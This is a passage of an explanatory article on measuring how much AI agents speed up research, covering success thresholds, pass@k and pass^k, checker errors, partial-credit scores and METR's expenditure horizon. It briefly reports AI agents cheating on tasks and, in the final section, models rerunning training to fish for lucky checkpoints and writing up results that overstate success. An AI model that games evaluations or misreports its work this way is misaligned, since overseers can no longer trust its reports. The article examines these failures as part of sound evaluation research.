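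Thresholds also make steady progress look uneven. Suppose a new model raises success in the third band from 65% to 81% and changes nothing else. For a researcher who already delegated that band, the speedup rises from 1.67x to 1.76x. Under the 80% rule, the band now qualifies for the first time, so the speedup rises from 1.35x to 1.59x, a percentage increase more than three times as large. An improvement from 65% to 79% would not have changed the speedup under that rule.

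### Extrapolating to 99%

No band in this week passes a 99% threshold. Shorter tasks might, but how short they would have to be depends on how an AI's failures build up during a task.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest possibility. On this model an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the time a person would need. Success then declines like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life:

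P(t) = 2^(−t ÷ h50)

A task twice as long is like two tasks in a row that must both succeed, so an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks succeeds on a quarter of two-hour tasks. Similarly, an agent with an 80% chance of completing each of three tasks completes all three about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is therefore about a third of its 50% horizon. Its 99% horizon is about a seventieth of its 50% horizon, and each additional nine (99.9%, 99.99%) divides the length by about ten.

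Ord also converted these ratios into delays. If horizons double every seven months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about a year after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon reaches it about four years after. At the November 2026 pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the same ratios give delays of about six months and just under two years.

The constant-failure-rate model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, close to METR's 15, but 93 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, more than three times METR's 27. Later analyses therefore added a second parameter. As *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) recounts, Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves, which let the failure rate rise or fall during a task. A shape parameter of 1 means a constant rate, and a lower value means that failure becomes less likely as the agent gets further. Hamilton estimated values between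 0.6 and 0.9 for the best AI models and about 0.37 for people. Ord then concluded that AI agents probably do not have a constant failure rate after all.

The choice of curve makes little difference near the 50% horizon but a large difference at 99%. The next table shows extrapolations from the published horizons of two models. METR's logistic curve and the Weibull curve both pass through the 50% and 80% horizons, while the constant-rate curve has only one parameter, so it passes through only the 50% horizon.

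| Curve | 99% horizon, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% horizon, Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 51 seconds | 4.2 minutes |
| METR's logistic curve | 38 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Weibull | 21 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

For Opus 4.5, the answers differ by a factor of 100. Two of the three curves also imply that Opus 4.5 is less reliable on very short tasks than the older model, even though its 50% horizon is almost five times as long. This is more likely an artefact of extending a flat curve far beyond the data than a real difference between the models.

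*Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out that a mix of easy and hard tasks can make the failure rate fall over time, even if agents don't become more dependable as they work. The hard tasks produce most of the early failures, so the tasks still running later are disproportionately easy. Repeated runs on the same tasks can show whether the fall comes from this mix or from agents becoming more dependable, but a horizon curve can't. If agents do become more dependable during a task, early checks catch the most failures. If the tasks differ in difficulty instead, time is better spent working out which ones to give to agents.

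### Why strict thresholds are hard to measure

METR reads even the 80% horizon off a curve fitted to tasks of all lengths, rather than estimating it separately. The curve has only two parameters, so results on long tasks affect the 80% horizon. If an agent starts succeeding on a few very long tasks that it used to fail, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the agent has not become worse at any task. Such flattening would produce the combination seen in Opus 4.5, a long 50% horizon and a short 80% horizon. METR would prefer a more flexible curve, but its suite has too few tasks to fit many more parameters.

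METR estimates that measuring at 99% success would require around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length. An AI that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure, so a perfect score on 300 tasks is only just convincing evidence of 99% reliability. METR's whole suite has 228 tasks across all lengths. Running each task more often is a poor substitute for adding varied tasks, because an agent that always succeeds on one task may always fail on another, and the sample has to include the rare kinds of task it fails.

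The tasks must also be nearly free of faults. If 2% of them are broken or have a wrong answer key, even a perfect AI scores only 98%, so its 99% horizon is zero. The same 2% would have little effect at lower thresholds. With a steepness of 1, it would shorten the 50% horizon by 4% and the 80% horizon by 10%, assuming every AI fails the faulty tasks.

METR's experience suggests that getting faults below 1% would be difficult. When it revised its suite in January 2026, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 more, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or an AI could easily cheat. These tasks made up about a third of the suite, though not all of them gave wrong results. METR also reviews suspicious runs for cheating and rescores them, and at a 99% success threshold a handful of disputed runs could decide the result.

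Finally, the relevant tasks would be very short. METR notes that it is harder to design such tasks and to get reliable human times for them. In the original suite, tasks under a minute came from a separate collection of single-step exercises, and Kwa and colleagues observed a jump in success rates at the boundary between those exercises and the longer tasks. Most models' 99% horizons would have fallen near or below that jump, so they would have reflected the difference between the two collections as much as the models' reliability.

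### Which threshold to report

The reasons for using 50% are mainly statistical. An AI's success rate changes fastest with task length around the 50% point, so estimates there are the most precise and the least affected by faulty tasks or a poor choice of curve. The 50% horizon also suits measuring trends. METR argues that since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, horizons at stricter levels probably have too. The step from 80% to 99% is large, however, and this argument assumes that reliability improves evenly at all levels.

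Critics reply that the 50% horizon is the best measured but not the one people need. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50% a low bar and points out that no data exist at 95% or 99%. Marcus was responding to alarm over Claude Mythos Preview, which some commentators thought had exhausted METR's tasks. Marcus argued that it had done so only at 50%, and that the same tasks left plenty of room for improvement at 80% and more at 95%. The published figures support this, since an 80% horizon of about four hours is well within the range that METR's old suite could measure.

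A stricter threshold doesn't make the test tasks more realistic. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, warns that readers can overinterpret the 80% figures too. METR's tasks are scored automatically and require no coordination with other people or agents. Few penalize mistakes or limit resources. An AI that completes 80% of these tasks may complete far fewer tasks of the same length in a real project. Naam makes a similar complaint using AI companies' records of their own work, where tasks with an 80% success rate are only minutes long.

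The formula for expected human time uses the success rate at each task length, which the fitted curve supplies, so a speedup can be calculated without choosing a threshold such as 50% or 80%. Nguyen and Fithian regard a plot of success against human time as a more complete summary than any single horizon. The first published curve for Claude Opus 4.5 gives a success rate of 72% on one-hour tasks and 53% on four-hour tasks. If instructions and checking take a quarter of the time needed to do the task by hand, and all failures are noticed, those rates give speedups of 1.9x and 1.4x.

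### Comparing with human reliability

Using a fixed threshold assumes that people would meet it, but METR's contractors often did not. In Kwa and colleagues' data, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the shortest tasks but in only 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at the longer ones. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes using the human success rate at each task length instead of a fixed threshold. An AI's horizon is then the length of the longest task on which it is at least as reliable as the people METR tested, which is where the fitted curves for the AI and for people cross.

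AI looks more capable when its reliability is compared with that of people instead of a fixed success rate. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2.3 hours, but it was more reliable than the human baseline on tasks of up to 4.5 hours. By METR's curve, GPT-5 succeeded on only about 37% of tasks of that length, and the people did no better. Horizons measured against the human baseline doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The human curve implies a success rate of 22% on 16-hour tasks and about 3% on month-long ones, so requiring 50% at those lengths would hold AI to a standard that the tested people could not meet.

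The faster growth comes partly from how the two curves cross. When they have similar steepness, a small change in one moves the crossing point a long way. Suppose people have a 50% horizon of 2 hours and a steepness of 0.6, and an AI has a 50% horizon of 3 hours and a steepness of 0.8. The curves cross at about 10 hours. If the AI's steepness falls to 0.7 and its 50% horizon stays the same, they cross at 34 hours, while the AI's 80% horizon drops from 32 minutes to 25. The same change is therefore a more than threefold improvement by the human standard, no change at 50% and a decline at 80%. If the two curves become equally steep while the AI has the longer 50% horizon, they never cross, and the AI's horizon by the human standard is infinite.

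METR plays down its human success rates because the contractors had weak incentives to finish long tasks, and people who give up make AI look more reliable by comparison. The proposal accepts that the baseline is weak, but argues that imperfect data on people are still a better guide to human-level performance than a percentage with no known connection to what people can do. In its projection, raising the assumed human success rate on 16-hour tasks from 22% to 50% moves the date at which AI would exceed human reliability at every task length from September 2026 to December 2026. Raising it to 80% moves the date to April 2027.

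A delay of a few months offers little reassurance because the projection extends the human curve well past the longest tasks that people attempted and relies on a growth curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. The author found that the statistical support for that curve depended heavily on which models the analysis included. Extrapolating the steepness of the AI curves directly gave a date around 2029. The results from November 2026 suggest that no single date would fit all research work. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimization tasks, but Newsroom America reports that models still did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

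Human reliability affects the speedup whichever horizon is used, because a person who redoes an AI's failed task can fail too. In the 40-hour week, the researcher always succeeded by hand, and delegating tasks in the 55% band took 70% of the by-hand time after rework, a speedup of 1.43x. Suppose instead that each of the researcher's attempts at these tasks succeeds 60% of the time, and the researcher retries until one does. Getting an accepted result by hand then takes 1.67 times the task's length on average. With the AI going first, it takes 0.25 + 0.45 × 1.67, or 1.0 times the length, so the speedup rises to 1.67x. This assumes that the tasks the AI fails are no harder for the researcher than the others. If they are harder, the speedup rises less.

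## Counting one attempt or the best of several

An AI that fails a task can try again, just as a person can. A benchmark score therefore depends on how many attempts the AI gets and how many of them must succeed. Evaluators use three measures:

- pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.
- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts succeed.

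If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If an AI's chance of success on each independent attempt (p) is 50%, the same AI on the same tasks has a pass@4 (at least one of four attempts succeeds) of 94% and a pass^4 (all four succeed) of 6%.

### Where the measures come from

*SPoC* (2019) used a forerunner of pass@k to evaluate a system that turns pseudocode into C++ programs. The system could compile and run up to 100 candidates per problem, and succeeded if one passed the test cases. The best version succeeded on 44.7% of problems.

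Running exactly k attempts per task gives a noisy estimate of pass@k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the estimator that is now standard. The evaluator runs n attempts at a task, with n at least as large as k, and counts the successes, r. The estimate is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from those n include at least one success:

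pass@k = 1 − C(n − r, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the evaluator averages the result over all tasks. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k because pass@k measures whether an agent can discover a solution, while customer service needs consistency. The matching estimator is

pass^k = C(r, k) ÷ C(n, k)

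Suppose an agent succeeds in five of ten runs. Of the 210 possible sets of four runs, five contain only failures and five contain only successes. The estimates are therefore 97.6% for pass@4 and 2.4% for pass^4. Putting the observed 50% into the simple formulas gives 94% and 6%. This amounts to letting the same run be drawn more than once, so on average it understates pass@k and overstates pass^k.

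The best settings for an AI also depend on the measure, including temperature, which controls how random the output is. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8. More varied attempts are worse on average but more likely to include a success.

### Why attempts are not independent

Repeated attempts at the same task can be far from independent. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) is 50%. Its chance of at least one success in four attempts (pass@4) is only 65%, and its chance of succeeding on all four (pass^4) is 35%. With any number of attempts k, pass@k can't rise above 67% and pass^k can't fall below 33%.

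For a given task, the runs are independent because nothing passes from one to the next. But a researcher usually doesn't know in advance how likely the agent is to succeed at the task. A failed attempt is evidence that the agent lacks a skill the task needs or that the instructions are unclear, and either problem would also affect the next attempt.

The split into thirds is approximate. METR now runs each task six times, and an agent with a 90% success rate on a task would succeed in all six runs about half the time. With more runs, GPT-5 might therefore fail some of the tasks it "always" completed.

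Other benchmarks show the same pattern. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, has an average solve rate of 27% per attempt on a set of 128 math problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries at each would solve 96% of them. At the measured solve rates, ten tries solve 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. The data come from *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which collected 10,000 attempts per problem and found many problems that the models could solve but rarely did.

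Correlation between attempts makes pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, higher than the single-attempt success rate raised to the power k. In *CORE-Bench* (2024), which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research, an agent using GPT-4o succeeded on 22.2% of the hardest version's tasks in a single run and on 8.9% in all three runs. If the attempts had been independent and the tasks equally hard, the second figure would have been 1.1%.

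Switching to another model has limited benefit because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar calculates that dividing the attempts between Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B would add 5 percentage points if their failures were independent, but the actual gain was 1.6 points.

### What retries do to the speedup

Take the four-hour task again, with 30 minutes of human attention per attempt. The researcher allows up to three attempts and does the task by hand if all of them fail. For now, assume the researcher's check catches every failure.

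If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, the researcher needs a second attempt in half of cases and a third in a quarter. That averages 1.75 attempts, or 52.5 minutes. All three attempts fail in one case out of eight, so redoing the task adds 30 minutes when averaged over all cases. The total is 82.5 minutes, a speedup of 2.9x.

The calculation changes if the tasks split into thirds as they did for GPT-5:

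| Kind of task | Attention for attempts | Redoing by hand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds | 30 min | 0 min | 30 min |
| Succeeds half the time | 52.5 min | 30 min | 82.5 min |
| Never succeeds | 90 min | 240 min | 330 min |
| Average | 57.5 min | 90 min | 147.5 min |

The speedup is 240 ÷ 147.5, or 1.63x, barely more than the 1.6x for a single attempt. Retries save 67.5 minutes on each task where the agent succeeds half the time but waste 60 minutes on each task it can never do.

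Two attempts would give a speedup of 1.66x, slightly better than three. Another attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds the break-even rate, which is still 12.5%. That chance is 16.7% after one failure and 10% after two, so the researcher should do the task by hand after the second failure. If attempts were independent, the chance would stay at 50% and giving up would never make sense.

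Recognising tasks the AI cannot do saves more time than retrying them. A researcher who did those tasks by hand from the start would average 117.5 minutes per task, a speedup of 2.0x. Failed attempts can also show what was wrong with the instructions, and a revised prompt may then have a much better chance of success than the same prompt run again.

GDPval also assumes that attempts are independent when it estimates a 1.39x speedup for an expert who keeps asking GPT-5 for new attempts. It divides the time per attempt by the average win rate of 39%, which treats every new attempt as having a 39% chance of winning, whatever happened before. If there are tasks on which the model never wins, an expert who kept asking for new attempts would never finish them.

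### Picking out the correct attempt

A high pass@k saves time only if the successful attempt is easy to identify. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an "oracle" that already knows the tests choose the best attempt. When their fine-tuned model wrote 100 programs per problem, at least one was correct for 77.5% of problems. Choosing the program to which the model assigned the highest average probability, without running any tests, solved 44.5%, not far above the 37.7% for a single attempt.

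Taking the most common answer has similar limits. In Iyengar's data, majority-vote accuracy on the mathematics problems stayed near 43% as the number of attempts grew, while the share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose to 98%. More votes don't help if the correct answer is rare, because a wrong answer still wins.

Retries are much more useful when a program reliably tests each attempt, because the researcher doesn't have to review the failures. Suppose the researcher spends 10 minutes writing instructions once, lets the program test as many attempts as needed, and spends 20 minutes reviewing one that passes. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of being correct, the speedup would approach 8x. With the split into thirds, it can't exceed 2.3x, because no attempt succeeds on a third of the tasks and the researcher still does those by hand.

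### When the checker accepts wrong answers

Most checkers sometimes accept a wrong answer. Let m again be the share of failures that get past the check, and suppose the checker accepts every correct attempt. The researcher takes the first attempt that passes. Iyengar's formula for the chance of ending up with a correct result after at most k attempts then becomes

p ÷ (p + m(1 − p)) × [1 − ((1 − p)(1 − m))^k]

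The part in square brackets is the chance that the checker accepts at least one attempt, and it approaches 1 as k grows. The fraction in front is the share of accepted attempts that are correct, and more attempts don't change it. With m at 25%, the chance of a correct result can't exceed 80% when p is 50%, or 31% when p is 10%.

If the agent can never do a task, every extra attempt gives the checker another chance to accept a wrong answer. Even a checker that accepts only 1% of wrong answers has a 63% chance of accepting at least one in 100 attempts.

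The next table applies this to the split into thirds. The checker misses a quarter of failures, and each missed error adds 40 hours. The researcher again spends 30 minutes per attempt and does the task by hand if no attempt passes.

| Attempts allowed | pass@k | Ends with a correct AI result | Ends with a wrong AI result | Speedup timed until acceptance | Speedup including missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
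| 1 | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 2.0x | 0.57x |
| 3 | 62.5% | 59% | 26% | 2.8x | 0.34x |
| 10 | 67% | 60% | 38% | 3.5x | 0.24x |

Allowing more attempts raises pass@k and the speedup measured up to acceptance, but the true speedup falls. Going from one attempt to three would save time here only if a missed error led to less than about 4.3 hours of lost time, which is barely longer than the task takes by hand.

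Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this effect in short programming problems. They let models retry until a program passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then checked it with a much larger set. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy problems early and the later attempts all went to harder ones. When the harm from a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even if computing was free. When the harm was large enough relative to the benefit, it was best not to try at all. The models are old, but the limit follows from the arithmetic and applies to any AI whose checker makes mistakes.

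A checker can also become less reliable as the AI improves. Among 17 models, Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed the ordinary tests ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Stronger models write fewer wrong programs, but their wrong programs are harder to catch, so a value of m measured on last year's model may be too low for this year's.

Adding checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar compared a single verdict from an AI judge with the majority of nine verdicts. On difficult science questions, the majority raised the share of correct final answers by up to 4.8 percentage points. On mathematics problems, it made almost no difference because a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges in the pool.

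Checkers can also reject correct work. In Iyengar's data on agents fixing software bugs, filtering a single attempt through an AI checker cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. A strict checker is more useful when there are other attempts to fall back on.

### Which measure fits which research

pass@k suits a search for one working result that is easy to recognise. A researcher who wants a faster kernel (a small program that runs a calculation on a graphics chip) can test each candidate's output and time it. A proposed counterexample to a conjecture is often quick to verify too. Failed attempts then cost mostly computing power. RE-Bench's best-of-k scores apply the same idea to results that vary in quality. Formal proofs are an especially good case, because Stroebl and colleagues note that a proof checker does not accept wrong proofs. It can't tell whether the formal statement captures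 what the researcher meant, however, so a person still has to read that.

pass^k suits a procedure that must work every time, such as a pipeline that processes new experimental data each night without anyone reviewing the output. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be a useful assistant when a person reviews its work, but unacceptable when its output is final.

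Correlation between attempts is an advantage here because trial runs help predict later ones. If a researcher has a task of the GPT-5 kind and doesn't know which third it belongs to, the chance that the next 20 runs all succeed is about 33%. If three trial runs succeed on cases with known answers, that chance rises to 89%, because the agent would pass all three only one time in eight on a task where it succeeds half the time.

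However, a published pass^k overstates how often an agent would complete a chain of k different tasks. Under the same split, an agent has a 35% chance of completing one task four times in a row but only a 6% chance of completing four unrelated tasks.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes pass@k as an upper bound on success over repeated attempts and pass^k as a lower bound on consistent performance. Much research fits neither measure. If a researcher delegates an analysis once and cannot quickly tell a good result from a bad one, pass@1 is the relevant figure.

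### Repeated-run results from 2026

Evaluators still mostly report pass@1. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine evaluations in the company's main index. Four of them run each task only once, so they can't measure consistency. When the company repeats tasks, it generally averages the results into a single pass@1. One exception, outside the index, is its data-analysis test, AA-AnalystAgent, which reports pass^5 on 80 tasks.

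Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task of two benchmarks. They scored consistency as the average of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time, so it means little without the success rate. Consistency was low to modest for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

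The most detailed figures come from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), in which Li, Ko and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. A program checked the final state of the database. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | pass@1 | Never succeeded in 20 runs | Mixed results | Succeeded in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
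| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 21% | 32% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 9% | 66% | 25% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 29% | 25% | 46% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 6% | 80% | 13% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 11% | 82% | 7% |

The last three columns are shares of the 507 tasks. Li and colleagues report a higher pass^20 for Kimi-K3, 17.6%, because they used the simple formula, which gives some credit to tasks with 19 successes out of 20.

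GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same pass@1 but differ greatly in how consistently they fail the same tasks. If these were four-hour tasks that needed 30 minutes of attention per attempt, and every failure were noticed, both models would give a speedup of about 1.8x on one attempt. Allowing three attempts would leave GPT-6 Astra at 1.8x but raise Kimi-K3 to as much as 2.9x. The 2.9x figure assumes that all tasks with mixed results are equally hard, which is the best case for retries. For work that must succeed 20 times in a row, GPT-6 Astra is more than three times as likely as Kimi-K3 to succeed.

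The tasks were business tasks rather than research, and some of the variation between runs came from the AI model that played the customer, which phrased its replies differently each time. Retries are also easier on a benchmark than in a company. Li and colleagues reset the database before every attempt, whereas a real agent that refunds the wrong order has to undo the refund before trying again. Many failed attempts also ended normally after making valid changes to the database, so a person choosing among attempts would have to inspect the records.

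## Partial credit and continuous scores

Pass@k and similar metrics score every attempt as a success or a failure, but the success of much research is a matter of degree. A new training method can be 2% or 20% faster than the old one, and a failed analysis can still produce a clean dataset. Partial credit records these differences but does not measure how much human work remains.

### Where the points come from

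Some evaluations use rubric points, which a grader awards for parts of the work or for its overall quality on a fixed scale. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes an experiment in which agents had six days to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors then graded the results as conference reviewers. They gave one agent's paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, and rejected both. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the research team's own account, adds that the agents gave up their most ambitious targets within the first day. A score of 2 out of 6 therefore doesn't mean that a third of the research is done, and someone who wanted a publishable paper might have to start again.

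Other evaluations normalise a measured result between a starting solution and a reference solution:

score = (agent's result − starting result) ÷ (reference result − starting result)

The solution the agent starts with scores 0, and the reference solution, usually an expert's work, scores 1. Suppose the task is to lower a model's prediction error from 4.0, and the reference reaches 3.0. An agent that reaches 3.4 scores 0.6. If the task had started from a better model with an error of 3.5, the same result would score 0.2.

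Some scales don't put the reference at 1. In a data-compression task from Vals AI's *RSI Index*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 0.50 even though it nearly matched the reference program, needing 1.2505 bits per byte, within 0.6% of the reference's 1.2435.

A third kind of score is the fraction of a known improvement that the AI recovered. The arithmetic is the same, but the top of the scale is a gain people have already achieved or a known ceiling. One example from safety research is "performance gap recovered", which is used when a weak model teaches a stronger one. A student no better than its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches its own full ability scores 1. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, two researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and nine instances of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five more days. The second score is 4.2 times the first,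 but the speedup is unknown because nobody measured how long the researchers would have needed to reach 0.97. Anthropic then tried the winning method on one of its production models and found no statistically significant improvement, so the score of 0.97 had saved no time for a team that needed a method for that model.

### Why an average score is not a share of time saved

In the earlier example of ten four-hour tasks, the researcher spends 30 minutes per task on instructions and checking, or five hours in all. The agent's average score is now 0.6, and the researcher has to finish whatever it left undone.

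| What the agent delivered | Hours to finish | Total hours | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six tasks complete, four blank | 16 | 21 | 1.9x |
| Every task 60% done, remainder takes 40% of the by-hand time | 16 | 21 | 1.9x |
| Every task 60% done, remainder takes 70% of the by-hand time | 28 | 33 | 1.2x |
| Every task 60% done, researcher discards all of it | 40 | 45 | 0.89x |

The last row shows the result of pass-or-fail scoring. No task passes, so the speedup is calculated as if the researcher redid all ten by hand. If the drafts were usable and finishing them took 70% of the full manual time, pass-or-fail scoring would show a slowdown when there was a modest gain.

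The general formula replaces the failure rate with r, the average share of the by-hand time needed to finish the AI's output:

S = T ÷ (c + rT)

The share r equals one minus the score only if every point takes the same amount of human time to earn. Few evaluations measure r directly, but some researchers have estimated how long people would need to fix code that already passes its tests.

Equal gains in a score rarely take equal time. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. METR estimates that each 1% cut in training time cost contributors about $200 of labour in the early records and about $2,500 in the later ones. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, the time needed rose from 1.3 hours to about 16. The early records mostly borrowed known techniques, and the estimate leaves out the time other people had spent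 inventing them.

Agents' scores flatten in a similar way. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) tracked average scores on 134 tasks as agents worked for up to 12 hours. The fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.8 gives 0.30 after one hour, 0.45 after four and 0.51 after twelve, so the last eight hours add only 0.06. The models' curves also cross. GPT-5.5 is level with Opus 4.8 after one hour and behind it after twelve, but its fitted curve levels off at a higher score. A comparison of continuous scores is therefore incomplete unless it states the time budget.

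### RE-Bench

The best-known early comparison across time budgets is RE-Bench, which METR released in November 2024. Wijk, Lin and colleagues built seven open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks, such as speeding up a kernel, and collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts. They normalised scores as above, with the starting solution at 0 and a strong reference solution at 1.

With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

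These budgets are totals across attempts. The 32-hour human score is the best of several eight-hour attempts, and an agent could likewise divide its hours among many short runs and keep the best. Best-of-k scores fairly describe work where a program can easily score each attempt. But four experts working eight hours each are not equivalent to one working 32, because one person could build on the results of the first day's experiments.

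The agents' fourfold lead at two hours is a ratio of scores, not of times. The experts had overtaken the agents by eight hours, so they had also passed the agents' two-hour score by then. This means the agents reached that score at most four times as fast as the experts. For higher scores, the agents' time advantage shrank and then reversed.

The pass mark matters as much as the budget. Among the experts' attempts, 82% improved on the starting solution but only 24% matched the reference, so whether most attempts count as successes depends on the standard. Kwa and colleagues later included RE-Bench in the tasks used to estimate METR's time horizons and applied their pass-or-fail cut-off to its scores. If the cut-off is 0.6, an agent whose runs improve from 0.1 to 0.5 makes no measured progress, while one whose runs improve from 0.58 to 0.62 goes from failure to success.

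The 2024 results no longer describe the best models. In TasteVal, a 2026 benchmark described below, experts worked for a median of 67 hours per attempt, and the strongest models still outperformed them on average. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so TasteVal doesn't directly update the RE-Bench figures, but it does show that experts no longer outperform AI simply because a problem takes more than a day.

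### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR proposed a measure that needs no pass mark. An agent's expenditure horizon on a problem is the spending at which the agent and human researchers would make equal progress. With a smaller budget the agent achieves more for the money, and with a larger one people do. METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun:

1. Choose a problem with one number to improve, and a starting point. METR used the competition's 78th record, from March 2026, which had a training time of 85.56 seconds.
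2. Estimate what progress costs people. Two leading contributors reported spending about 140 hours on six records that together cut 9.8% from the training time, or 14 hours per 1%. METR combined this with an AI judge's estimates for other records and settled on about 16 hours, or $2,500 per 1%.
3. Run the agent and plot its best result against its spending, including both the model's fees and the computing time for experiments. METR let each agent spend up to $10,000 over five days.
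4. Find where the two curves cross. For Claude Opus 4.8 this was at $3,300, which would pay for 22 hours of a researcher's time and a gain of 1.3%. For GPT-5.5 it was at $2,300.

The curves cross because the agents' returns diminish faster than people's. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) suggests this may happen because an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, like a picker who can reach only the lower branches. The agent finds these quickly and cheaply, but running it again does not yield the same gain. In one case the paper cites, an agent tried about 700 changes to a training program in two days and kept about 20, for a total gain of 11%.

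METR objects to binary cut-offs for two reasons. A pass-or-fail score discards information, so evaluators need more runs to tell two models apart. It also leaves the budget unspecified, which did little harm when agents stopped improving long before they had cost as much as a person, but matters once they keep improving at that level of spending. Measuring in money also includes the cost of experiments, which a time horizon ignores and which took 70–90% of the budget in most of the NanoGPT runs.

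The horizon depends heavily on the estimated cost of human progress. If a 1% gain costs people $1,000 instead of $2,500, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls from $3,300 to $120. If it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR argues that the ranking of models is more stable than the dollar figures, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 do have similar horizons under each assumption.

A continuous score still needs a rule for which improvements count. Because training times vary from run to run, METR re-ran every claimed improvement at least 40 times, and the apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. The competition's maintainer then reviewed the surviving changes by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and judged some too brittle to merge. METR estimates that the mergeable changes made up about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. If only those changes count, the final gains are roughly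 0.9% and 0.5%, and the horizons are at most about $2,250 and $1,250.

An expenditure horizon also doesn't measure savings, because at the crossing point the agent has cost as much as people would have and the financial saving is zero. The saving is largest earlier, when another dollar buys the same progress from the agent or from people. If an agent achieves a 1% gain for $1,000 and then slows down, switching to people at that point saves $1,500. A research speedup measures human time instead, so it can be large even at the crossing point if supervising the agent and validating its results takes much less than 22 hours.

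METR's measure suits problems where progress is smooth and easy to verify. It covers agents working alone. A researcher working with an agent might do better than either would alone, but METR did not measure that combination.

### Rediscovering a human method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of a less predictable kind of progress, inventing a training technique. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of one AI chip's time). Epoch AI compared their techniques with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-developed method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over the baseline, and Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

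The 15% figure reflects a choice to compare training methods after similar running times, which lowers Sol's score because its technique made training much slower. A more generous assessment gives 35%. Both models fail if they must match SDPO, but Sol passes if any real improvement over the baseline is enough, although its technique seems to have been copied from earlier methods.

Both models also reran nearly identical training and kept the best results, which made random variation look like progress. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye excluded these gains. A researcher who relied on the models' own write-ups would have reported that both succeeded.

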